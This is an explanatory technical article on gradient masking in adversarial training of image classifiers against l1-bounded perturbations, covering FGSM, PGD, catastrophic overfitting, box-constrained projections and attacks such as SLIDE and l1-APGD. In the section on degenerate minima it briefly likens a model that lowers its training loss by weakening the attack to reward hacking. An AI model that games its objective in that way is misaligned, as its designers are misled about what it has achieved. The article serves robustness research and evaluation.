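# Gradient masking in adversarial training against l1-bounded perturbations

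## What is adversarial training, and what does it mean for a model to mask its gradients?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier resistant to small, deliberately harmful changes in its input. The classifier trains on images that an attack algorithm has altered to make it fail. The attack finds these alterations by following the model's gradients, the derivatives that measure how the model's error responds to each input value. Training can cause gradient masking, in which the model changes so that its gradients no longer guide the attack to effective alterations. The model then looks robust because the attack fails, but a better attack still breaks it. Gradient masking is unusually hard to eliminate when the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all input values, limits the size of the alterations.

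### Small changes, and three ways to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation for such inputs in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear model's weight vector has $n$ entries of average magnitude $m$, adding $\varepsilon$ to every input value with a positive weight and subtracting $\varepsilon$ from every value with a negative weight raises the output by $\varepsilon m n$. Each value changes by at most $\varepsilon$, but the total effect grows with the number of values, and an image can have thousands. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes of 0.25 per pixel made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered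 images.

Whether a change counts as "small" depends on the norm used to measure it. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A threat model is the set of perturbed inputs an attacker may use. Here it contains all valid images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, where $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget. Most experiments on this subject use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1.

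An l-infinity attacker may shift every value in the image by 8 grey levels out of 255, which gives an l1 distance of about 96, eight times the l1 bound of 12. Spread evenly, an l1 perturbation of size 12 changes each value by roughly one grey level, but the attacker can instead change a dozen values from 0 to 1. The l1 norm deserves separate study because it permits large changes to a few pixels, which should not change a classifier's prediction since most of the image stays the same.

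Training a model against l-infinity attacks does little to protect it against l1 attacks. In Croce and Hein's comparison, one l-infinity-trained model correctly classified 88.7% of unaltered test images, but only 4.9% under l1-AutoAttack, a standard set of l1 attacks, at a budget of 12. A counterpart trained against l2 attacks correctly classified 26.9% under the same attacks.

### A minimisation wrapped around a maximisation

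The standard statement of the problem comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an image with correct label $y$, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The set $\Delta$ contains the permitted perturbations $\delta$. For l1 attacks on images, these are the perturbations with $\|\delta\|_1 \le \varepsilon$ that also keep every value of $x+\delta$ between 0 and 1 (the box constraint). In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that keep even that loss low.

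The attraction of this formula is that it promises something about all attacks at once. If the inner maximum is small for a given image, no permitted perturbation fools the model there, whatever algorithm an attacker might invent. Unfortunately the promise attaches to the true maximum, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that computing it is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Training has to make do with an attack that returns some permitted perturbation $\hat\delta$, for which

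$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\hat\delta),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big).$$

Adversarial training in practice therefore reduces the left-hand side, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss and can fall to zero while the worst-case loss stays the same. The method is thus only as good as its inner maximisation. By the same inequality, robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack, is an upper bound on true robustness, because another attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed.

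The weight update has a related weakness. Adversarial training finds a perturbation, holds it fixed and adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this step when the perturbation maximises the loss, because the gradient of the maximum loss then equals the gradient at that perturbation. But the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack only comes close to the maximum, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

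### One step or many

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It replaces the loss by its linear approximation at $x$ and maximises that exactly. Over an l-infinity ball the answer lies at a corner, where every value has moved by the full budget in the direction of its own gradient:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

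If the gradient were constant across the ball, this perturbation would increase the loss the most. It becomes a less accurate estimate of the worst case as the loss curves more.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient at each point it reaches:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\Delta}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

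The operator $\Pi_\Delta$ moves any perturbation outside the threat model to the nearest permitted one. The search usually starts at a random point. For another norm, the attack replaces the sign-based step with the step of length $\alpha$, measured in that norm, that most increases the linear approximation of the loss.

The extra accuracy takes more training time. According to *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), an epoch (one pass through the training data) of FGSM training takes about as long as two epochs of ordinary training, while training with $N$ PGD steps is typically $N$ times slower than ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10. Their 2017 model correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

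### Gradients that lead nowhere

Both attacks use the gradient to choose how to change the input, so they can fail either because the model has no adversarial examples within the budget or because its gradients do not point to the ones that exist. The term gradient masking goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which applied it to defences that produce a model without "useful gradients". Under the more precise definition in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), a defence masks its gradients if following them from a given input does not lead towards the closest adversarial examples.

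The problem is that those examples still exist. Some early defences smoothed a model's output until its gradients were almost zero. An attacker could then train a substitute model with usable gradients, attack it, and apply the same perturbations to the original model. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concluded that a defence remains open to this kind of attack if it hampers the search but leaves the mistaken predictions in place.

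Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences from a single leading conference relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. In most of their cases, the designers had built something into the model, such as a non-differentiable operation, that was bound to spoil the gradients. They distinguished this from masking that a model acquires during training without anyone intending it, a distinction that matters for adversarial training.

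### Catastrophic overfitting

Sometimes this happens abruptly. Wong and colleagues found that a model's accuracy under PGD could suddenly drop to 0% during FGSM training, and they called this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines it as happening when, at some epoch, accuracy suddenly rises under the weaker attack used for training and suddenly falls under a stronger attack used for testing.

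Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this when they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Within one epoch, gradient alignment also fell from 0.95 to 0.05. This is the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, and it equals 1 where the loss is linear. Gradients at neighbouring points were now almost perpendicular, so a single long step based on one of them was little better than a step in a random direction.

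Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) observe in *SORA* that the collapse leaves clean accuracy intact, so monitoring clean accuracy alone would not reveal it. They also observe that FGSM accuracy can rise above clean accuracy. Images altered to cause errors then cause fewer errors than the originals, which should by itself raise suspicion.

Gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting are easily confused because the second usually produces the first. Catastrophic overfitting happens at a particular point in training, while gradient masking is a property of the model itself. One can test a finished model for masking without knowing how it was trained, and a badly designed defence can have it from the start. Masking also varies in degree and depends on the attack. After the collapse in the ResNet-18, the gradient at the original image pointed in the wrong direction for a single full-length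 step, but a sequence of short steps still found adversarial examples easily. A model on which the short steps also fail because of misleading gradients is a harder case.

Neither term refers to ordinary overfitting, where a model fits its training images closely and does worse on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD collapses on the training images too, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe the model as having overfitted to the weaker attack. Robust overfitting, a slower decline in robust accuracy on test images as adversarial training goes on, appears to be a separate phenomenon. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that kept gradients aligned, FGSM training ran for up to 200 epochs with no collapse, but training beyond 30 epochs still slightly reduced robustness on the test set.

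### Why training can favour a weak attack

An explanation of how training arrives at such models was available before the event had a name. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, asked what happens to the min-max objective once FGSM stands in for the inner maximisation. The quantity to minimise becomes the average of $L(f_\theta(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}),y)$, and a sufficiently flexible model can bring it near zero in two quite different ways. In one, the true maximum is itself near zero and the model is robust. In the other,

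$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}),y\big)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big),$$

so the loss is low because the attack has become bad at its job. They called this a degenerate minimum. It is reachable because the weights enter the objective twice: they determine how the model classifies the perturbed image, and, through the gradient, they determine which perturbation the attack proposes. The training loss cannot tell the two solutions apart. Tramèr and colleagues compared the result to reward hacking, where an agent scores well on its formal objective by means its designer never intended.

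They tested the idea on a version of Inception v3, an image classifier for the large ImageNet collection, that earlier researchers had trained against a one-step attack. They measured the attack's quality by dividing the loss it reached by the loss an iterative attack reached. This ratio was 19% on the ordinary model and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average gradient was larger on the trained model (0.17 against 0.10), so flat gradients did not cause the difference.

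The strongest evidence of gradient masking comes from testing perturbations computed on one model against another. An undefended Inception v4 had an error rate of 31.1% on perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network, compared with 39.2% on those computed on the ordinary Inception v3. The trained network's perturbations were therefore weaker in general, and it had not simply learned to classify them well. The trained network also had an error rate of 26.6% on perturbations computed from its own gradients, compared with 36.3% on those computed on Inception v4. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, so the trained network's gradients must be a poor guide to which perturbations raise its error rate.

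Teymourian and colleagues give an example of this in a collapsed model that had trained on FGSM steps of 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply for steps of 2/255 but stayed high for steps of 6/255, which is closer to where the training attack always landed.

### The presumed cure

All these failures came from one-step training against l-infinity perturbations, and for some years the remedy seemed to be training with more attack steps. There was decent evidence for this. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that uses only gradients. Athalye and colleagues, who broke many other defenses, judged that PGD training did not cause obfuscated gradients. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step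 Adversarial Training*, compared the losses that FGSM and PGD reached early and late in training. The gap between these losses grew under FGSM training but stayed small under PGD training, and they stated that the small steps of iterative methods prevent masking.

Wong and colleagues started each step of FGSM training at 8/255 from a random point, which raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 44.01%. They credited the greater variety of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed that variety from ten-step PGD training by forcing every perturbation into a corner of the l-infinity ball, where FGSM perturbations always lie. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for the unmodified version. This suggests that PGD training works because of its iterations rather than the variety of its perturbations, at least for this norm. Even with the random start, the accuracy of FGSM training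 collapsed again at a budget of 10/255.

One-step l-infinity training has improved considerably since then. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, an FGSM variant reaches 26.3% robust accuracy in well under half the time that a form of PGD training takes to reach 26.9%. However, the method the paper proposes still suffers the collapse late in training at one setting.

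Multi-step training can also fail. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw two-step PGD collapse at larger budgets, and Teymourian and colleagues write only that catastrophic overfitting occurs "more prevalently" in single-step training. Still, training with ten steps prevented it at ordinary l-infinity budgets. For the l1 norm, however, Croce and Hein reported in 2021 that training was prone to catastrophic overfitting even with a multi-step attack.

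## Why is the worst l1 perturbation harder to find than the worst l2 or l-infinity one?

Each iteration of projected gradient descent takes a step and then projects the result. For l-infinity, both operations have simple, exact formulas. For l1, the textbook step changes only one input value at a time, and the usual shortcut for the projection leaves part of the attacker's budget unused. The true worst case is out of reach for all three norms, so "harder" means that a gradient-based attack with a given number of steps tends to end further from it under l1.

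### One gradient, three different steps

Close to the current image, the loss is roughly linear in the perturbation:

$$L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+g^{\top}\delta,\qquad g=\nabla_x L.$$

The steepest ascent step is the $\delta$ that makes $g^{\top}\delta$ as large as possible while its norm stays within $\varepsilon$.

Under the l-infinity norm, this is the FGSM step, which moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ because using one value's allowance takes nothing from the others. Under the l2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain to $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, and a step along the gradient itself reaches that limit. Under the l1 norm, all the values draw on one shared budget. A unit of budget spent on value $i$ raises the linear approximation by $|g_i|$, so the best plan is to spend everything on the value with the largest gradient. If that value has index $j$ and $e_j$ is the vector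 with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, the three steps and their linear gains are:

$$\delta_\infty=\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g),\quad \text{gain } \varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$$

$$\delta_2=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\quad \text{gain } \varepsilon\|g\|_2$$

$$\delta_1=\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_j)\,e_j,\quad \text{gain } \varepsilon\max_i|g_i|$$

Take an input with four values, a gradient of $(3,-2,1,0.5)$ and a budget of 1. The l-infinity step is $(1,-1,1,1)$, the l2 step is about $(0.79,-0.53,0.26,0.13)$, and the l1 step is $(1,0,0,0)$.

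The l1 step is also unstable. Suppose the second entry of the gradient changes from $-2$ to $-3.01$. The l-infinity step stays the same and the l2 step turns somewhat, but the l1 step jumps from $(1,0,0,0)$ to $(0,-1,0,0)$, a right-angle turn. When the two largest entries are nearly equal in magnitude, a very small change in the gradient can cause such a jump.

There is also a more practical problem: each gradient computation changes only one value out of thousands. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, judged this attack too inefficient for adversarial training. Their replacement, SLIDE, changes every value whose gradient exceeds a chosen percentile, all by the same amount. They ran both kinds of attack for up to 1,000 steps on undefended models for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and with a suitable percentile the denser steps reached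 a far higher loss. The single-value step did worse even though it is optimal for the linear approximation, because the formula optimises only one step at a time and an attack needs a good sequence of steps.

Maini and colleagues made a similar change. At each step, their attack draws a random number between 5 and 20, moves that many values, and divides the step length equally among them. All of these attacks are forms of coordinate descent, moving along a few coordinate axes at a time. *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that this strategy biases the attack towards sparse perturbations and links it to the instability of l1 training.

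### Many ways to spend a budget of 12

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an l1 budget of 12 permits very different perturbations. The table shows three, each of which changes all the values it affects by the same amount.

| Values changed | Change to each value | Euclidean length of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 3.46 |
| 31 | about 0.39 | 2.16 |
| 3,072 | about 0.004 | 0.22 |

If an attacker spreads an l1 budget of 12 evenly over at least 576 values, the perturbation fits inside the usual l2 and l-infinity budgets (0.5 and 8/255), and a model that is robust to l2 attacks already withstands it. The l1 threat model adds new attacks when the attacker concentrates the budget on fewer values. The attacker must then choose which values to change, and there are more than $10^{33}$ ways to choose 12 values from 3,072.

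For a linear model, this number doesn't make the search hard, because the gradient is the same everywhere and sorting its entries gives the worst perturbation. In a neural network, the gradient at the original image describes the effect of very small changes, but a concentrated l1 attack may move a value from 0 to 1. An l-infinity attack relies on each gradient entry over only about 1/32 of that distance.

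An l1 step relies more heavily on each gradient entry it uses than an l-infinity step does. It depends on only a handful of entries, and if those are misleading, the whole budget goes to the wrong places. An l-infinity step adds up the effects of 3,072 small changes, so a few wrong entries barely matter. Total distance does not explain the difference, since an l-infinity perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, not far from that of the 31-value perturbation in the table.

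The choice of locations to perturb matters even more under the l0 norm, which counts the changed values and ignores the size of each change. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* that one-step l0 attacks choose poor locations, and that the loss surface is more rugged in l0 training than in l1, l2 or l-infinity training. The problem is milder under the l1 norm because an attacker can spread the budget across several locations.

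### What the box does to the step

The formula for the l1 step leaves out the box constraint, which prevents any value from moving by more than 1. At a budget of 12, the formula can therefore never be used without modification.

The box also affects attacks in the other norms, but much less. Suppose that pixel values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and that an attack pushes some of them by $a \le 1$. On average, the box then cuts off a fraction $a/2$ of the push. This is about 1.6% for an l-infinity attack at 8/255, 19% for an l1 attack that pushes 31 values by 0.39, and 50% for an l1 attack that pushes 12 values by 1.

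Croce and Hein worked out the steepest step for the set that the attacker really faces, the l1 ball intersected with the box. Let $r_i$ be the room that value $i$ has in the direction of its gradient: $1-x_i$ if the gradient is positive and $x_i$ if it is negative. Their Proposition 2.2 amounts to this procedure:

1. Sort the values by the size of their gradients, largest first.
2. Move each value in turn to the edge of the box.
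3. When the remaining budget no longer covers a full move, spend what is left on the next value and stop.

In symbols, if $(1),(2),\dots$ is the sorted order and $m$ is the smallest number of values whose combined room is at least $\varepsilon$, then

$$|\delta^*_{(i)}|=\begin{cases} r_{(i)} & i<m\\[2pt] \varepsilon-\sum_{l<m} r_{(l)} & i=m\\[2pt] 0 & i>m\end{cases}$$

and each change has the sign of its gradient. The procedure is optimal because any other plan spends some budget on a value with a smaller gradient while a value with a larger one still has room. Shifting that budget to the larger gradient can only raise the gain.

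Take the gradient $(3,-2,1,0.5)$ again, with a budget of 1, at the image $x=(0.9,\,0.2,\,0.5,\,0.4)$. The first value has the largest gradient but can rise by only 0.1. The second can fall by 0.2 and the third can rise by 0.5. That uses 0.8 of the budget, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the fourth value, which has room for 0.6. The correct step is therefore

$$\delta^*=(+0.1,\,-0.2,\,+0.5,\,+0.2),$$

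and its linear gain is $0.3+0.4+0.5+0.1=1.3$. The formula without the box would put the whole unit on the first value. Clipping the result to the box leaves a change of 0.1 and a gain of 0.3, less than a quarter of what was available, and nine tenths of the budget is gone.

Repeating the step does not help if the first value, now at 1, still has the largest gradient, because the attack will select the same impossible move again. Maini and colleagues point out that an attack can get stuck in a loop this way, so they restrict it to values that can still move. Tramèr and Boneh also skip values that are already at the edge of the allowed range. This prevents the loop, but changing one value per step is still slow.

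How slow depends on how many values the correct step changes, which is the subject of Proposition 2.3. Croce and Hein assume that the pixel values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that no gradient entry is zero. The room $r_i$ is then uniform too, whichever way the gradient points. The number of changed values, written $\|\delta^*\|_0$, is the number of uniform random amounts one has to add up before the total reaches $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon\le(d-1)/2$, where $d$ is the number of input values, its expected value is

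$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta^*\|_0=\sum_{m=1}^{d}P\big(r_1+\dots+r_{m-1}\le\varepsilon\big)\;\ge\;\frac{\lfloor 3\varepsilon\rfloor+1}{2}.$$

For a budget of 12, the lower bound on the number of values changed is 18.5, and the exact figure is about 24.7, or about 0.8% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image. Each value has room to move by one half on average, so 12 units fill roughly 24 values, and the last one is usually only partly filled. An attack that took ten steps and moved one value in each would reach ten values, which have room for only about 5 of the 12 units on average.

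The update sparsity, $k$, is the share of input values that one step changes. Tramèr and Boneh chose percentiles by experiment, and the default for their attack on CIFAR-10 is $k=0.01$, or 31 values. Croce and Hein think their own proposition at least partly justifies such choices, and they suggest $2\varepsilon$ as a rough guide to the number of changed values.

But 24.7 is an average over random images, and individual images can be far from it. An image whose values are all 0.5 requires 24 changes. A pure black-and-white image requires 12, because every value that can move can move by 1. If all the values were 0.9 and all the largest gradients were positive, the step would change 120 values. The best number depends on both the image and the gradient, so any fixed $k$ will be wrong for many images.

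*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) had already used the filling rule in an l1 attack based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for optimising over a constrained set. At each step $t$, the attack finds the best point for the linear approximation by moving values to the edge of the box in order of gradient size. It then averages this point with the current one, giving the new point a weight of $1/t$. Since an average of permitted images is also permitted, the attack never needs a projection.

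Even so, the optimal linear step does not guarantee a strong attack. Tramèr and Boneh tested an earlier Frank–Wolfe attack from the same group, and it did much worse than their denser steps. They suspected that the cause was the shrinking weight given to each new step. By the tenth step, a new gradient can contribute only a tenth of the perturbation, so an attack that starts badly has little chance to recover. Croce and Hein also did not use the optimal step directly, because they thought that steps changing only about $2\varepsilon$ values would make progress too slowly. Their own attack, l1-APGD, begins with steps that change many more values.

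### Getting back into the permitted set

After a step, the perturbed image may lie outside the l1 ball, the box, or both. The projection should then return the closest image in Euclidean distance that lies inside both.

For l-infinity, the closest point that lies in both the ball and the box is easy to find. Both restrict each value separately, so together they give it an interval, and clipping every value to its interval gives the closest point. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) notes that the problem is harder for l1 and l2, because the values share a budget, and derives closed-form solutions for both.

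Croce and Hein observe that the two earlier l1 attacks took a shortcut by projecting onto the l1 ball alone and then clipping the result to the box. Projection onto the ball reduces the size of every change by the same amount $\lambda$, stopping at zero, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the remaining sizes add up to the budget. Clipping then shortens any change that crosses the edge of the box. The result is always a permitted image, but often not the closest one.

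For the same image, $x=(0.9,\,0.2,\,0.5,\,0.4)$, and a budget of 1, a proposed change of $(0.8,\,-0.1,\,0.6,\,0)$ is too large because its l1 size is 1.5. The ball projection uses $\lambda=0.2$ and gives $(0.6,\,0,\,0.4,\,0)$, whose size is exactly 1. But the first value can rise by only 0.1, so clipping to the box reduces the perturbation to $(0.1,\,0,\,0.4,\,0)$, which uses only half the budget. The ball projection shrank the second and third changes to fit a large first change within the budget, and clipping then removed most of that first change.

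Exact projection enforces both constraints together. Clipping the proposal to the box gives $(0.1,\,-0.1,\,0.5,\,0)$, whose $\ell_1$ norm of 0.7 is within the budget, so it needs no further shrinking. With the gradient from before, the linear gain is 1.0 instead of 0.7.

The gap can be wider. For a proposal of $(0.8,\,-0.2,\,0.6,\,0.4)$, projecting and then clipping leaves a perturbation with an $\ell_1$ norm of 0.57. Exact projection gives $(0.1,\,-0.1,\,0.5,\,0.3)$, which uses the full budget of 1.

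The general formula makes the source of the loss clear. Let $v$ be the proposed change and let $r_i$ now be the room that value $i$ has in the direction of $v_i$. The exact projection gives value $i$ a change of size

$$w_i=\max\big\{0,\;\min\{|v_i|-\lambda,\;r_i\}\big\}.$$

If the proposal fits the budget after clipping to the box, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise $\lambda$ is the number that makes the $w_i$ add up to $\varepsilon$. Projecting onto the ball and then clipping gives the same formula, but with the $\lambda$ that makes the sizes add up to $\varepsilon$ before the limits $r_i$ apply. For any given $\lambda$, the sizes add up to at least as much without the limits as with them. The shortcut therefore needs a $\lambda$ at least as large, and every change is the same size or smaller than under the exact projection.

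Lemma 2.1 in Croce and Hein states the consequence. With $u=x+v$ for the proposed image, $P_S(u)$ for its exact projection and $A(u)$ for the shortcut,

$$\|P_S(u)-x\|_1\;\ge\;\|A(u)-x\|_1.$$

The inequality is strict under fairly weak conditions. The proposal must exceed the budget, and its projection onto the ball must lie outside the box. Either the exact projection must also use the full budget, or at least one proposed value must differ from the original and lie within the box. In the example with sizes 0.7 and 0.5, the second value meets this last condition because the proposal moves it from 0.2 to 0.1, which is within the box.

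Croce and Hein conclude that the shortcut "hides" part of the threat model from the attack. The shortcut doesn't move an image that is already permitted, so every permitted image can still be reached in principle. But an attack with long steps keeps landing outside the permitted set, and the shortcut keeps pulling it back too far, which makes images near the outer surface hard to reach in practice. Those images matter because Croce and Hein expect the loss to peak on the set's low-dimensional faces (its edges and corners), where most values are either unchanged or at 0 or 1.

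They measured the effect in a simulation with random images, random starting perturbations and steps as long as the whole budget. The exact projection stayed on the surface of the l1 ball, but the shortcut ended up far inside it when a step changed fewer than about 50 values. SLIDE's default on CIFAR-10 is to change 31 values per step, well within that range. The effect is largest for sparse steps because they change each value more, so more of the change falls outside the box.

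Computation time is no reason to prefer the shortcut. Kang and colleagues had avoided the exact projection as "a complicated operation", but Croce and Hein gave an algorithm that spends most of its time sorting a list of $2d$ numbers, so its running time grows with $d$ at the same rate as that of the ball projection alone. *L1 Projections with Box Constraints* (2010) had already studied the problem in optimisation, and noted that the box causes problems for its simplification unless each value's interval contains zero. In an attack, every interval contains zero because leaving a value unchanged is always allowed.

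The exact projection helps some attacks much more than others. Croce and Hein ran several l1 attacks for 100 iterations with each projection on two CIFAR-10 models, one robust to l1 attacks and one to l2 attacks. The exact projection gave better results in almost every case, but it helped the two older attacks only slightly and l1-APGD a great deal. l1-APGD still beat the older attacks when all of them used the exact projection, so much of its advantage must come from how it chooses its steps. The box also seems to cause problems for attacks that don't use gradients. When Croce and Hein adapted the Square Attack, a random search, to the l1 norm, clipping its perturbations to the box gave poor results, and they replaced clipping with the exact projection.

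### The number of values to change

An l1 attacker must also choose the sparsity of each update, meaning how many input values it changes. Standard l2 and l-infinity attacks don't require this choice, because their steepest step changes every value with a non-zero gradient.

Croce and Hein tested how much the choice of $k$ matters by running SLIDE for 100 iterations on 12 CIFAR-10 models with five values of $k$. The default of 0.01 worked best against eight models, 0.03 against three, and 0.001 against one, which was known to mask its gradients heavily.

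A poor choice of how many values each attack step changes can make a model look much more robust than it is. One of the 12 models was the l-infinity-trained model, whose robust accuracy under l1-AutoAttack is only 4.9%. Its robust accuracy appeared to be 34.0% when each step changed about 3 values, 14.2% with 31 values, and 59.4% with about 307.

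## How can a robust l1 model be told from one that masks its gradients?

High robust accuracy under l1 attacks can mean that the model is robust, that its gradients mislead the attack, or that the tester set up the attack badly. Bad setup is more of a concern for l1 than for the other norms, because a poor choice of sparsity can by itself make a weak model look robust. A tester can reduce the doubt by using gradient attacks that rarely need tuning to work, then checking the results against an attack that doesn't use gradients.

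### From SLIDE to l1-APGD

SLIDE, the attack that Tramèr and Boneh designed, starts from a perturbation of zero and repeats the same few operations:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the perturbed image.
2. Ignore any value that is already at the edge of the box and that the gradient would push further out.
3. Keep the entries of $g$ whose magnitude reaches a chosen percentile $P_q$, replace each with its sign, and set the rest to zero.
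4. Scale the result to a fixed l1 length $\gamma$ and add it to the perturbation.
5. Project the perturbation back into the permitted set.

In symbols, with $r$ for the perturbation and $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$e_i=\begin{cases}\text{sign}(g_i) & |g_i|\ge P_q(|g|)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad r\leftarrow \Pi\Big(r+\gamma\,\frac{e}{\|e\|_1}\Big).$$

For CIFAR-10 at an l1 budget of 12, Croce and Hein ran SLIDE with the 99th percentile and a step length of 3.06. Each step moves 31 values by about 0.1 each, so four steps are enough to reach the budget. After that, the attack can only improve by redistributing the perturbation among values, and it keeps the same sparsity and step length until the end.

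Maini and colleagues used an attack that changes a random number of values at each step. Its step length on CIFAR-10 is 1, so each chosen value moves by between 0.05 and 0.2. They used 50 steps in training and 100 in testing, and observed that the randomness helped reduce gradient masking. But the number of values changed doesn't depend on the image or on how the search is going.

l1-APGD does take account of both. Its step has the same form as SLIDE's, but Croce and Hein combined it with the exact projection and with rules that reset the sparsity and the step length during the run. The first steps change a fifth of all values, which is 614 on a CIFAR-10 image, and have a total length equal to the budget. Each of those values moves by only about 0.02, or five grey levels. At regular checkpoints (every four iterations in a run of 100), the attack takes the image with the highest loss so far,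 $x_{\text{best}}$, and sets the fraction of values to change to

$$k=\frac{\|x_{\text{best}}-x\|_0}{1.5\,d},$$

where the numerator counts the changed values and $d$ is the total number of values. The next updates are thus a third sparser than the best perturbation.

The step length depends on whether $k$ is still falling. If the new $k$ is at least 95% of the previous one, the best perturbation has almost stopped getting sparser, which suggests that the steps are too long to refine it. The attack then divides the step length by 1.5, but never takes it below a tenth of the budget. If $k$ has fallen by more than 5%, the attack returns to the full step length and restarts from $x_{\text{best}}$.

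Suppose the best perturbation at the first checkpoint changes 300 values. The next steps each change 200 values, far fewer than 614, so the step length stays at 12 and each value moves by 0.06. If the best perturbation later settles at 45 changed values, the steps each change 30. Once that number stops falling, the step length drops from 12 to 8, then to 5.3, and eventually to 1.2. Croce and Hein did not set a final sparsity, but the updates ended up changing about $2\varepsilon$ values on average, in line with their calculation for the steepest step.

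An optional version of l1-APGD starts outside the permitted set. It spends the first 30% of its iterations with a budget of $3\varepsilon$, the next 30% with $2\varepsilon$ and the last 40% with $\varepsilon$, and it projects the result of each phase into the next, smaller ball. The loss probably peaks at the edges and corners of the permitted set, which lie inside a larger l1 ball and are easier to reach from there.

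On the two models for which Croce and Hein plotted whole runs, l1-APGD with 25 iterations reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy than either older attack with 100. It also has nothing for the user to tune. This helps in testing for masking because SLIDE can fail when its percentile or step length is badly chosen, whereas poor tuning is mostly ruled out as the reason when l1-APGD fails.

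### Four attacks in one test

l1-AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it. Two of them are l1-APGD with different losses, each with five random starts of 100 iterations. The first maximises the cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The second uses a ratio: it divides the gap between the model's scores for the correct class and for a chosen wrong class by a measure of how spread out the scores are. A model can make its cross-entropy almost flat by multiplying all its scores by a large number, but this leaves the ratio unchanged.

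The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, rather than maximising a loss within a budget. It succeeds if that perturbation has an l1 size of 12 or less. FAB runs nine times, once for each wrong class. Its search method is different, but it still uses gradients, so it isn't an independent source of information.

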